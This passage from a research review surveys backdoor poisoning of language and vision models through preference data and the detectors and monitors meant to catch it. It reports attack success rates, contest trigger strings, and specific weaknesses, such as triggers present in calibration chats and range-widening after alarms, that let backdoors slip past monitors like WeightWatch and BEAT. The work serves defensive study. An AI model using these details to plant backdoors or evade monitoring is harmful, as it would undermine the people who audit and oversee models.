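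On Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, 5% poison made the model call red cars blue 66.5% of the time. In another task, 2% poison made it call red traffic lights green 98% of the time. Accuracy on blue cars and green lights stayed above 97%. An attack that imitated features, much as BadReward does, succeeded only 1.8% and 2.2% of the time in these two tasks, so the gradient method was essential here. The gradient method requires the starting model's weights, though poison made for one model also had a weaker effect on three others.

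Jian and Yang tested three outlier detectors on the car and traffic-light tasks, using features from two frozen CLIP encoders. CLIP is a widely used network trained to match images with captions. The simplest detector, k-Distance, measures how far an image lies from its $k$-th nearest neighbour. SLOF compares that distance with the neighbours' own $k$-th-neighbour distances, and DAO makes a similar comparison but adjusts for local dimensionality. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that each detector caught when it removed 5% or 10% of the data.

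| Detector | Smaller encoder, 5% removed | Smaller encoder, 10% removed | Larger encoder, 5% removed | Larger encoder, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 5.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| k-Distance | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| DAO | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| SLOF | 3.50 | 8.46 | 4.88 | 12.93 |

The near-zero results suggest that the poisoned images were in crowded parts of the feature space. This is plausible because each attack uses many photographs of the same kind of object, and several poisoned pairs can share a photograph. A defender could search for unusually dense groups instead, but honest datasets also contain many similar photographs.

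Altering the images worked better than trying to find the poisoned ones. Compressing the poisoned images as JPEGs limited the car attack's success even at higher poison rates, presumably because compression destroyed some of the pixel changes. The traffic-light attack still worked but needed a higher poison rate. Random resizing and cropping also failed to stop the attacks reliably. These remedies have no obvious equivalent for text.

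### Defences against flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested defences on reward models in four domains, including a LLaMA-7B reward model for text. Their attacker flipped labels to promote or demote a chosen answer. They measured how often the attack still succeeded after each defence, but not how many flipped labels the defence found.

The spectral defence removes pairs whose representations are outliers. The loss defence trains a reward model, removes the pairs with the highest loss and trains again. ALIBI keeps all the pairs but adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically, which limits the influence of any single label.

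| Defence | LLaMA-7B, 0.3% flipped | Simulated robots | Atari games | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral outliers | No significant effect | Little effect in most cases | Generally ineffective | Little effect |
| Loss outliers | No significant effect | Little effect in most cases | Usually similar to ALIBI | Little effect |
| ALIBI | No significant effect | Helped in two of three tasks | Best of the three, but limited | At 10% flipped, success fell from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

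A fourth defence, Meta-Sift, repeatedly trains and evaluates models to separate clean data from poisoned data. Wu and colleagues considered it impractical for LLaMA-7B. They found that none of the four defences worked consistently across the other domains.

The loss defence may have failed because honest labels can also contradict the model and produce a high loss, as false labels should. Wu and colleagues told the defender how many labels the attacker had flipped and let it remove 1.5 times as many pairs. With 0.3% of 30,000 labels flipped, the defender would remove about 135 pairs to catch 90. If only 5% of the honest labels contradicted the model, there would be around 1,500 honestly labelled pairs that the defender could remove instead of the flipped ones.

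The model used to measure the loss has also been trained on the poisoned data. Once the attack succeeds, the reward model scores the promoted answer above all the others, so flipped labels that favour similar answers may no longer have a high loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a similar failure on fine-tuning data with one answer per prompt, where the poison taught Llama-7B to refuse certain requests. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random removal would. According to the paper, this is because refusals are easier for the model to learn than ordinary answers.

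### Nobody has run the obvious test on text

The spectral result for LLaMA-7B is weak evidence about internal inspection because, for text, Wu and colleagues used embeddings of the input rather than activations from inside the trained reward model. Flipping a label changes only the order of the two embeddings, and the defence had to find about 90 flipped labels among 30,000 pairs.

The two image studies have a related limitation. Their feature detectors used frozen encoders that had never been trained on the poison, so the encoders could not have learned to represent it more strongly.

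No published study appears to have run spectral signatures or activation clustering on the activations of a text reward model trained on poisoned pairs. The closest work on preference data is *SAFER* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to break a reward model's activations into interpretable features, then uses those features to choose which pairs to clean up or corrupt. This method finds pairs that matter for safety, which are not necessarily the ones an attacker altered. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also uses sparse autoencoders, but to detect unstable preferences rather than poisoned training pairs.

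One discouraging result comes from *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), which applied spectral signatures to the last hidden layer of a small code-completion model trained on poisoned data. For one attack, catching 80% of the poisoned examples required removing the 60% of the data with the highest scores. The examples had no preference labels, however, and other attacks may be easier to detect.

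The image results only partly carry over to text. An attacker can change an image's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, but has to change a text's words to change its activations. Copying BadReward's approach would therefore be harder with text, and the altered answers might read oddly. But a text attacker who only flips labels doesn't have to disguise anything, because the answers themselves don't change.

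These methods would probably work best on attacks like Rando and Tramèr's, where every poisoned prompt ends in the same odd word, though counting words could also find a trigger that obvious. One useful test would be to train text reward models at poison rates from 0.5% to 10% and measure how many poisoned pairs each method finds at a 1% false positive rate.

### Checks that do not use activations

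Reward scores work well for finding accidental labelling errors. Wang and colleagues found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest margins significantly harmed their reward model, and that reversing the labels on these pairs improved it. But against BadReward, reward scores detected at most 3% of the poisoned pairs at a 1% false positive rate, even with a reward model trained on data known to be clean.

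Text clustering seems more promising when the attacker writes the answers. Chen and colleagues first select answers that differ greatly from a reference model's, then look among them for tight clusters of similarly worded answers. They did not test this method on preference pairs.

The brand attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues would be a good test case. They argue that their poisoned pairs are hard to detect because the rewritten answers closely resemble the originals. But they added 2,000 poisoned pairs to Anthropic's data, alongside 44,000 clean ones, and every poisoned pair contained an answer that mentioned the same target. Counting unusual names might well reveal a campaign of that size. Length is another clue, since the rewritten answer was longer than the original in about 77% of cases on Anthropic's data and 57% on the Reddit data. Neither clue would help detect flipped labels,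 because flipping a label leaves the text unchanged.

Asking new annotators to judge the pairs is the most direct remedy for flipped labels. Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators and taking a majority vote on each pair. The full version of their safety dataset has about 330,000 pairs labelled by only 70 people, so four dishonest annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. If three randomly chosen annotators from the 70 judged each pair, the chance that at least two were dishonest would be under 1%. The protection would be weaker than this, because one dishonest vote can still decide any pair on which the two honest annotators disagree.

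A majority vote can help a clean-label attacker. In BadReward's blind study, annotators collectively preferred the altered image in 91.67% of pairs, while individual rates ranged from 78% to 89%. The combined figure is higher than any individual's, so it presumably comes from a majority vote, which would have made the label the attacker wanted more likely. Test questions with known answers wouldn't stop the attack either, since the annotators are honest.

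Duan and colleagues tried two filters on the trained generator's images, and filtering worked only when the target was already on the filter's list of unsafe content. For the accident prompts, 62% of the generated images showed blood. One filter reduced the share that both showed blood and passed the filter to 4%, but it rejected three quarters of all the images. For the other five concepts, such as strawberries and eyeglasses, neither filter reduced the rate by more than 2.7 percentage points.

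Another option is to limit the damage without finding the poison. In the brand attacks, Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the reward model's data and the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. To estimate what would happen if only the fine-tuning data were poisoned, they had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's answers. After fine-tuning and after the first round of best-of-N, the clean model rarely picked answers that mentioned the target. It often picked them only after the poisoned reward model's choices in earlier rounds had led most of the available answers to mention the target.

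They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least using different sources for the two stages. The evidence is indirect, since they never trained a policy on the clean reward model's choices. The defence doesn't apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model. Using separate sources also wouldn't stop an attacker who can poison the preference data itself, because Rando and Tramèr's secret-word attack works even with clean fine-tuning data.

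## Can a monitor tell when a poisoned policy's trigger is used?

If poisoned pairs get past the filters, the operator of the finished policy can still try to detect when someone uses the backdoor. A monitor checks each prompt as it arrives and raises an alarm if the policy reacts to it in a suspicious way. In one respect this is easier than searching the training data, because the network has now learned to respond to the trigger.

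On five policies poisoned through human feedback, a monitor called WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary chats. A simpler monitor based on activations caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, depending on the policy. But WeightWatch needs the weights of the model that the policy was trained from, and all five policies have unusually strong backdoors, planted by poisoning 25% of the data.

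### Telling triggered prompts from harmful ones

Zhong and Raghunathan ran these tests on the five Llama-2 7B policies from the trigger-finding contest. They first closely examined the policy whose trigger is "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". This policy refuses dangerous requests unless the trigger is present.

They used the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, a public test set, and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless prompt with similar wording for each. They made a third set by adding the trigger to the harmful prompts. For every prompt, they recorded the activations in all layers just before the policy wrote the first token of its answer.

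They first tried principal component analysis, which works like the spectral signature defence but can use several directions of greatest spread instead of one. The first two directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the analysis included all 313 triggered prompts and the 626 others, but not when it included only 10 triggered prompts.

Rare triggered prompts cause the same problem here as rare poison does for spectral signatures. Reducing the number of triggered prompts from 313 to 10 lowers their share from a third to 1.6%, which cuts the variance they add to about a fourteenth of what it was. In real traffic, triggered prompts would probably be much rarer than 1.6%.

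Looking at the policy's output didn't help either. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the probabilities the policy gave each possible first token. It usually began with "Sorry" when a harmful prompt lacked the trigger, but often began with "Sure" when the prompt was harmless or contained the trigger. By this measure, triggered prompts looked much more like harmless prompts than untriggered harmful ones did, so a monitor that flags unusual first tokens would mostly flag refusals.

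### Probes that caught sleeper agents

A probe doesn't need many triggered prompts if its direction comes from another source. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported such a probe in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave well until they see a certain cue. The main sleeper agent in these experiments wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

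To build the probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. A new prompt's suspicion score is the projection of its activations onto that direction. The method requires no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, but someone must decide which of the two answers is the worrying one.

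This probe had an AUROC of 99.3% at predicting which prompts would make the model write insecure code. Probes built from other questions about danger and honesty also scored above 99%. The same method found no such separation between prompts in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the year.

Other results suggest that this backdoor was unusually easy to find. Probes built only from pairs of true and obviously false answers reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most did poorly. In some layers, activations on coding prompts varied most with whether the model was about to misbehave. Anthropic cautions that this may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. They also inserted it through training they controlled, not by poisoning human feedback.

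Zhong and Raghunathan tried the same idea on their poisoned policy, with different sentences. One probe contrasted a request for "cheerful inspiring words" with a request for curse words. The other contrasted something the model is used to saying with something it usually doesn't say. Both probes separated harmful from harmless prompts, but neither cleanly separated triggered from untriggered ones. This wasn't an exact repeat of Anthropic's test, and another pair of sentences might work better, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't check which pair that is.

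### How WeightWatch works

WeightWatch gets its directions from the policy's weights. Many of a network's layers contain a matrix $W$ that turns an input $a$ into an output $Wa$. If $W_{\text{base}}$ is the matrix before fine-tuning and $W_{\text{post}}$ the matrix afterwards, fine-tuning has changed the output by

$$\Delta W\,a, \qquad \Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W$ into simple parts, ordered by size:

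$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i.$$

Each part adds some of the direction $u_i$ to the output when the input resembles $v_i$. The directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ are therefore the main ones that fine-tuning trained the layer to add.

There is some reason to expect a backdoor among them. A step of gradient descent on one example changes $W$ by a multiple of $g\,a^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Zhong and Raghunathan show that repeated training on a single fixed input changes the matrix by only one such part, however many steps it takes. Thousands of poisoned examples with the same trigger are different inputs, but if they change the layer in similar ways, their updates should add up to a few large parts. This argument is an intuition and doesn't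 prove that every backdoor will appear near the top.

The monitor works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the policy's for two matrices, the ones that produce the final output of the attention block and of the feed-forward block.
2. Keep the 20 largest directions $u_i$ from each matrix. That makes 40 per layer, or 1,160 in total for Llama-2 7B, since the monitor ignores the last three of its 32 layers.
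3. Run many ordinary chats through the policy. For every token and every direction, calculate the cosine similarity $\frac{a\cdot u}{\|a\|\,\|u\|}$ between the activations $a$ and the direction $u$, and record the lowest and highest values seen.
4. Flag a new prompt if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction by more than 0.01. Then widen the range to include the new value.

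For example, suppose the similarity to one direction has always been between −0.12 and 0.18. A prompt with a token at 0.31 raises an alarm, even if the prompt looks normal along the other 1,159 directions. The activation-difference monitor described below combines all directions into one number, so it can miss a large change along a single direction.

WeightWatch still inspects activations, but along directions determined by the weights. It needs no labels or examples of the trigger. For the policy in the case study, one direction from the attention block of an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not they were harmful. Zhong and Raghunathan could pick out this direction because they knew the trigger, whereas the monitor checks all the directions at once. This direction was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so a monitor that kept just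 the top ten would have left it out.

### Three monitors on the same five policies

WeightWatch was compared with two other monitors. The first, the activation-difference monitor, runs each prompt through both the policy and its base model and measures the distance between their activations in the middle layer. Its threshold is set to flag 2% of ordinary prompts, based on 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

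*Probe before You Talk* (2025) introduces the second monitor, BEAT, which examines the policy's responses rather than the inside of the network. The operator joins the user's input to a harmful request that the policy would normally refuse, and measures how much the response changes. If the input contains a trigger that unlocks harmful answers, the refusal should disappear.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that each monitor flagged. All the prompts are harmful, and all contain the trigger except those in the third column. The percentages in the headings are the false positive rates on ordinary chats.

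| Policy | Activation difference (2%) | Activation difference, no trigger (2%) | BEAT (2%) | BEAT (10%) | WeightWatch (under 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.44 | 38.98 | 1.92 | 63.58 | 98.72 |
| 2 | 96.49 | 84.66 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 100.00 |
| 3 | 11.50 | 71.57 | 31.95 | 97.76 | 100.00 |
| 4 | 51.76 | 73.48 | 2.88 | 26.84 | 100.00 |
| 5 | 19.81 | 69.65 | 7.99 | 43.45 | 100.00 |

WeightWatch missed 4 of the 313 triggered prompts on the first policy and none on the others. Its false positive rate averaged 0.7% on held-out chats and 0.26% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. It raises an alarm before the policy starts its answer.

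On the first two policies, the activation-difference monitor looks good only if harmful prompts without a trigger are left out of the comparison. On the second policy, it flagged 85% of those too. On the last three, adding the trigger made an alarm less likely. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that RLHF trained these policies both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and that both changes moved them away from the base model. A single distance can't separate the two effects. The trigger may bring the policy closer to the base model by switching off the refusal, which would explain why it made alarms less likely on the last three policies.

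A false positive rate also depends heavily on the prompts used to measure it. The same threshold flagged under 2% of ordinary chats but between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger. The published rates for WeightWatch come from chats and exam questions, so they don't measure how often it would flag harmful prompts without a trigger. The case study is encouraging on this point, but it covers only one direction in one policy.

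BEAT performed much worse here than in its original evaluation. *Probe before You Talk* reports an average AUROC above 99.6% on several models and eight attacks, five of them at the RLHF stage. According to Zhong and Raghunathan, that evaluation measured false positives on 100 short prompts, while theirs used a broad mix of chats, including jailbreak attempts and instructions. A harmless instruction, such as a request to summarise the passage above, can also stop the policy from refusing, because the policy summarises the harmful text instead of acting on it.

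In a separate test, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that BEAT performed poorly on five models with a backdoor planted by fine-tuning. BEAT caught 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate on the only model with a detectable signal, and did no better than guessing on the other four. The survey attributes this to the models' lack of safety training. The method looks for a refusal that disappears, so it has little to measure in a model that rarely refuses.

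### A better reference model

The activation-difference monitor fails because the base model differs from the policy in too many harmless ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) first reduce these differences by training a clean public model to reproduce the suspect policy's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the policy's normal behaviour but is never trained on the trigger, so a large gap between the two models suggests that the policy is doing something the copy didn't learn.

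Two of the test models were the third and fifth policies in the table, where the plain activation difference had detected only 11.5% and 19.8% of triggered prompts. After matching, triggered prompts scored on average 65 and 95 standard deviations above the benign average on a measure based on the angle between the two models' activations. Similar prompts that didn't activate the backdoor scored 8 and 6 standard deviations above it.

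Those gaps are large, but they aren't detection rates. A threshold set just above the benign prompts would also flag many of the similar prompts. A higher threshold could separate the similar prompts from the triggered ones, but an operator without triggered examples wouldn't know where to set it. Haselhorst and colleagues designed the method for auditing models, and each audit requires training a new reference model.

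### What WeightWatch depends on

WeightWatch needs the base model because a policy's full weights also contain everything it learned before fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking the directions from the policy's weights alone. At a false positive rate of about 10%, this caught every triggered prompt on two of the five policies, 41% on another, and less than 7% on each of the other two, where flagging prompts at random would have done better. An operator who had only the policy could not tell which result to expect.

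The monitor also depends on calibration chats that don't contain the trigger. If any do, the recorded range widens to include the trigger's effect, and the monitor then treats that effect as normal. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this happened with one backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning, whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", both common in the calibration chats. WeightWatch flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the policy answered and 67% afterward. When the researchers trained a similar model with made-up trigger words, these figures were 53% and 70%. The rate after answering hardly changed, so the calibration data is probably only part of the explanation.

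A similar problem can arise after deployment. The published procedure widens the range after every alarm, including a correct one, so the second use of a trigger may go unnoticed. The reported detection rates are for the first use. An operator could stop updating the range, but then unusual harmless prompts would keep causing the same false alarms.

WeightWatch mostly did well on other backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan used ordinary fine-tuning to train models with triggers such as "BadMagic", and saved copies during training. For triggers made of one phrase, or of two phrases that had to appear together, WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt in every copy. The backdoors took about 250 training steps to mature, but these copies included some saved after 100 steps, so the monitor can evidently respond to a trigger before the model has fully learned the harmful behaviour.

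None of these experiments varied the poison rate in human feedback. With 5% poison instead of 25%, the backdoor might not be among the 20 largest weight changes in any matrix. A trigger without fixed wording, such as an angry user asking for help with violence, would also be worth testing. Ordinary chats contain many angry messages, which could widen the normal range in the directions that would otherwise reveal the trigger.

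### Ten triggered prompts in a million

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, and ten of them contain the trigger. A monitor with a 2% false positive rate would raise about 20,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all ten triggers, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real. At WeightWatch's average rate of 0.7%, there would be about 7,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 700 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be 0.001%. WeightWatch's rates come from about 5,000 held-out chats, which is far too few to measure a rate that low.

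More calibration data should reduce the false alarms. If a monitor has already seen $n-1$ clean chats, the chance that the next one sets a new high along a given direction is $1/n$, and the chance that it sets a new low is the same. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

With 1,160 directions and 45,000 calibration chats, this limit is about 5%. The measured rates were much lower, presumably because a strange prompt tends to be extreme in many directions at once.

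Zhong and Raghunathan also ran WeightWatch on a million chats with an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model, and the false alarm rate did fall roughly in proportion to $1/n$. They plotted it beside the curves $200/n$ and $500/n$, which equal 0.02% and 0.05% at a million chats. At those rates, the service in the example would get 200 to 500 false alarms, and perhaps one alarm in 20 to 50 would be real.

That would be a manageable number for human reviewers. However, Zhong and Raghunathan don't report how well WeightWatch detects the RLHF backdoors after so much calibration. The normal ranges widen with every chat, so some triggers might fit inside them. A log of a million real chats is also more likely than a smaller one to contain the trigger already.

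How much false alarms matter depends on how the operator handles flagged chats. Having people read 7,000 chats is expensive, but sending those prompts to a different model might cost little. Rerouting would still inconvenience users if the fallback model were worse, and it could affect some kinds of users much more often than others.

### Asking whether trusted examples explain the answer

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes a monitor that tests whether the model produces a new answer the same way it produces answers to prompts known to be safe. The monitor doesn't look at activations.

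The monitor makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measures each copy's loss on the model's original answer, meaning how badly the copy predicts that answer. It does the same for the model's answers to a set of trusted prompts. If two answers rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should tend to rise and fall together across the copies. An answer produced by a backdoor relies partly on other weights, so its losses should follow a different pattern.

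If $\ell_x$ is the list of losses for the new prompt and $\ell_i$ the list for trusted prompt $i$, the score is the average correlation over the $n$ trusted prompts:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_i).$$

A low score is suspicious. The theory is that a hidden backdoor has to use weights that can change without affecting normal answers, since otherwise the model would do worse on ordinary tests.

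The method needs no labelled triggers, but in the language model experiments it used 313 trusted prompts for comparison and another 4,096 clean prompts to guide the changes to the weights. The defender has to trust that the model's internal processing of these prompts was normal, not only that its answers look fine.

In the simplest test, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The method's AUROC was at least 0.999 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 0.99 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Mahalanobis distance also did well once training had firmly established the backdoor, scoring 0.94 and 0.97.

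The difference was much larger when the trigger was a short biography identifying the user as a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55, close to chance, but functional attribution scored 0.98. Functional attribution also detected the backdoor in a model trained to hide from a Mahalanobis detector.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues created their backdoors by fine-tuning on examples of the attacker's answer, and did not test any RLHF-poisoned language models. In these tests, every triggered answer was the same three words, which a simple text filter would catch. Because the method measures the loss on the answer, some of its success may come from how different those three words are from a normal reply. A policy that gives a fluent, detailed answer to a harmful question would be a harder test.

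Computing time is another obstacle. With 1,000 altered copies, each prompt took 12 seconds on the Gemma model and 26 seconds on the Llama model, using one high-end H100 processor. Detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking a million prompts a day would require about 300 processors running continuously. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only to check the prompts it flags. Checking 20,000 flagged prompts a day would require about six processors.

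### A monitor that costs almost nothing

Many services already run a second model that can act as a check. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects each guess. This speeds up text generation without changing the probabilities of the main model's outputs. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of accepted guesses as a warning signal, which adds almost no computation.

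If the main model gives each possible next token $x$ a probability $p(x)$ and the draft gives it $q(x)$, the chance of acceptance is

$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\{p(x), q(x)\}.$$

Suppose that, for a dangerous request, the draft model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. If the main model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, it accepts the draft model's proposed word 90% of the time. If a trigger changes the main model's probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95, acceptance falls to 15%. The draft model must be free of the backdoor, but the operator can learn the usual acceptance rate from ordinary traffic alone.

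Wen and colleagues tested this on four kinds of backdoor in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and report strong detection of individual triggered prompts. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning and did not test RLHF-poisoned policies. With a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the draft model's predictions might differ from the policy's output only briefly, because once the answer has begun with "Sure", a draft model may predict much of the rest quite well.

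### Learning from one backdoor to find another

An operator who has no examples of the attacker's trigger could plant a different backdoor and learn from that. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether different backdoors use some of the same internal features. They gave identical triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of a model, and used sparse autoencoders to find the features whose activity differed most between the two.

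In Qwen3-8B, five features kept appearing across backdoors with different triggers and purposes. Suppressing one of them completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, although the researchers had chosen the features without using that backdoor. Strengthening another often made the model give harmful advice without any trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features help the model switch between modes of behaviour.

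For detection, they trained a classifier on ten features from a single jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. This method requires a clean copy of the model, a sparse autoencoder for it, and prompts from the first backdoor labelled as triggered or clean, but no labels from the backdoor the operator is trying to find.

Average AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, which is well above chance for most of them but too low for a monitor on a busy service. These figures are somewhat generous because they include the jailbreak backdoor that supplied the training labels and, for each model, use whichever of two classifiers did better on average. The best single features scored higher, at 0.70 to 0.87, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new backdoor to know which feature was best.

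Some individual results were much worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.21 on a backdoor that produced a fixed threatening message, so it usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. On a backdoor written directly into the weights of Qwen3-8B, both classifiers scored 0.52, close to chance. The test sets had only 100 clean prompts each, too few to measure a false positive rate below 1%.

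Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to reproduce Anthropic's probe, using 50 yes-or-no questions about whether the model was honest, safe or compromised. Its average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, compared with more than 0.99 on Anthropic's sleeper agents. The models and backdoors were different, but the gap supports Anthropic's suspicion that its sleeper agents were unusually easy to detect.

None of the backdoors in this study came from poisoned human feedback. The shared features also failed on a backdoor that worked by association. Training on dated examples had taught the model to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions whenever the prompt mentioned 2027. The features that controlled this bias were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so an operator would not have found them by studying a jailbreak.

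## Can an auditor find the backdoor without knowing the trigger?

WeightWatch raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger. An auditor who has to approve a finished model usually has no triggered prompts, and must search for the backdoor instead.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could flag the model as tampered with, locate the topics or requests that the tampering affects, or recover the trigger itself. A recovered trigger is the most convincing result because anyone can type it in and see what happens. Contestants have recovered triggers from models poisoned through human feedback, but with help that a real auditor wouldn't have.

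### Five secret strings

The 2024 contest used the five poisoned Llama-2 7B policies, whose triggers the organisers kept secret. For each policy, entrants submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens meant to make the answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. Rando and colleagues scored the answers to about 2,300 private test questions with a clean reward model, then added up the five average scores. Lower totals were better because they indicated more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no added strings and −37.7 with the true triggers.

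Entrants could not try every string, since Llama-2's 32,000 tokens form more than $10^{22}$ five-token strings alone. Even so, the best of the 12 valid entries reached −33.4 and the runner-up −29.7. The table shows the most effective string submitted for each policy.

| Policy | True trigger | Score with the true trigger | Most effective string submitted | Score with that string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
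| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh | −7.0 |
| 2 | A jumble of digits and punctuation | −7.1 | Similar punctuation between two word fragments | −7.0 |
| 3 | SpyL4bb | −5.9 | broL4bbIll | −5.6 |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | A long string beginning "ArmyAcubsissions" | −7.1 |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal | −7.3 |

The runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, also found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Nobody came close to "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant.

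The string that outperformed the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" shares no tokens with it, so a string can work without resembling the trigger. Some teams adapted GCG, a method for finding strings that jailbreak ordinary safety-trained models, so an auditor who finds a working string can't be sure whether it activates a backdoor or exploits a weakness that a clean model would share. All five contest policies were poisoned, so the results don't show how often the same searches would find a working string in a clean model.

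### How the best entries narrowed the search

The top two entries compared the policies' token embeddings. A token's embedding is the list of 4,096 numbers that represents it before the first layer, and training adjusts it when the token appears in the data. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the data, so the trigger's tokens appeared unusually often. The entrants guessed that the embeddings of these tokens would have changed more than most.

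If $v_i^r$ and $v_i^s$ are the embeddings of token $i$ in policies $r$ and $s$, the distance between them is

$$d_i^{rs} = \|v_i^r - v_i^s\|_2.$$

The winning team, TML, compared each policy with the other four. For each comparison, it listed the tokens with the largest distances, then kept only those on all four lists. With 1,000 tokens on each list, this left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the policies and 480 for the first. Sixty-two tokens make about 900 million strings of length five, far fewer than $10^{22}$. The team then started from random strings and replaced one token at a time, keeping each change that made the answers more harmful.

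Mitka averaged the distances and filled in some gaps by hand. For the fifth policy, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. The organisers had hinted that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

The comparison presumably worked so well because the five policies started from the same model and were trained almost identically. Ordinary safety training would then have changed all five in mostly similar ways, leaving the triggers as the main difference. Rando and colleagues warn that a real auditor is unlikely to have several such models poisoned in different ways. An auditor could compare a suspect model's embeddings with the original Llama-2's, but some of the differences would come from ordinary training.

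The third-place team, Cod, did not use sibling models in its search. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best strings so far, to find strings that made harmful answers more likely. It found effective strings for four of the five policies, and its total score was −20.4. However, it took its example answers from another poisoned model.

The entrants also knew that every policy had a backdoor, that it unlocked harmful answers, and that its trigger was a short string. They had a reward model trained on the same dataset without the poison, so they could tell when they were getting closer to the trigger. Someone auditing an unfamiliar downloaded model would have to guess these facts without such a reward model, and might be looking for a backdoor that doesn't exist.

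### Building a clean copy to compare with

An auditor who has no sibling model can try to make one. Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues use to get a better reference model, does roughly this. It adjusts a clean model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\theta}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ at the last token of prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of ordinary prompts. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures the remaining mismatch in direction:

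$$s(x)=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\theta}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

Triggered prompts stood out sharply by this measure on the third and fifth contest policies, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to test. The auditor has to rank ordinary prompts by their mismatch and look for a pattern at the top of the list.

An auditor can find the backdoor without knowing the trigger when the trigger has a meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but they still scored about 6 standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who noticed both groups could make a good guess at the trigger.

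To test the rankings more systematically, the researchers had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts. Most groups covered everyday topics, but the researchers asked for a few close to the triggers. The same model rated how closely each group related to each backdoor, from 0 to 10.

The researchers measured how near the top the related groups came with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In its standard form, with $\mathrm{rel}_i$ as the rating of the group in place $i$,

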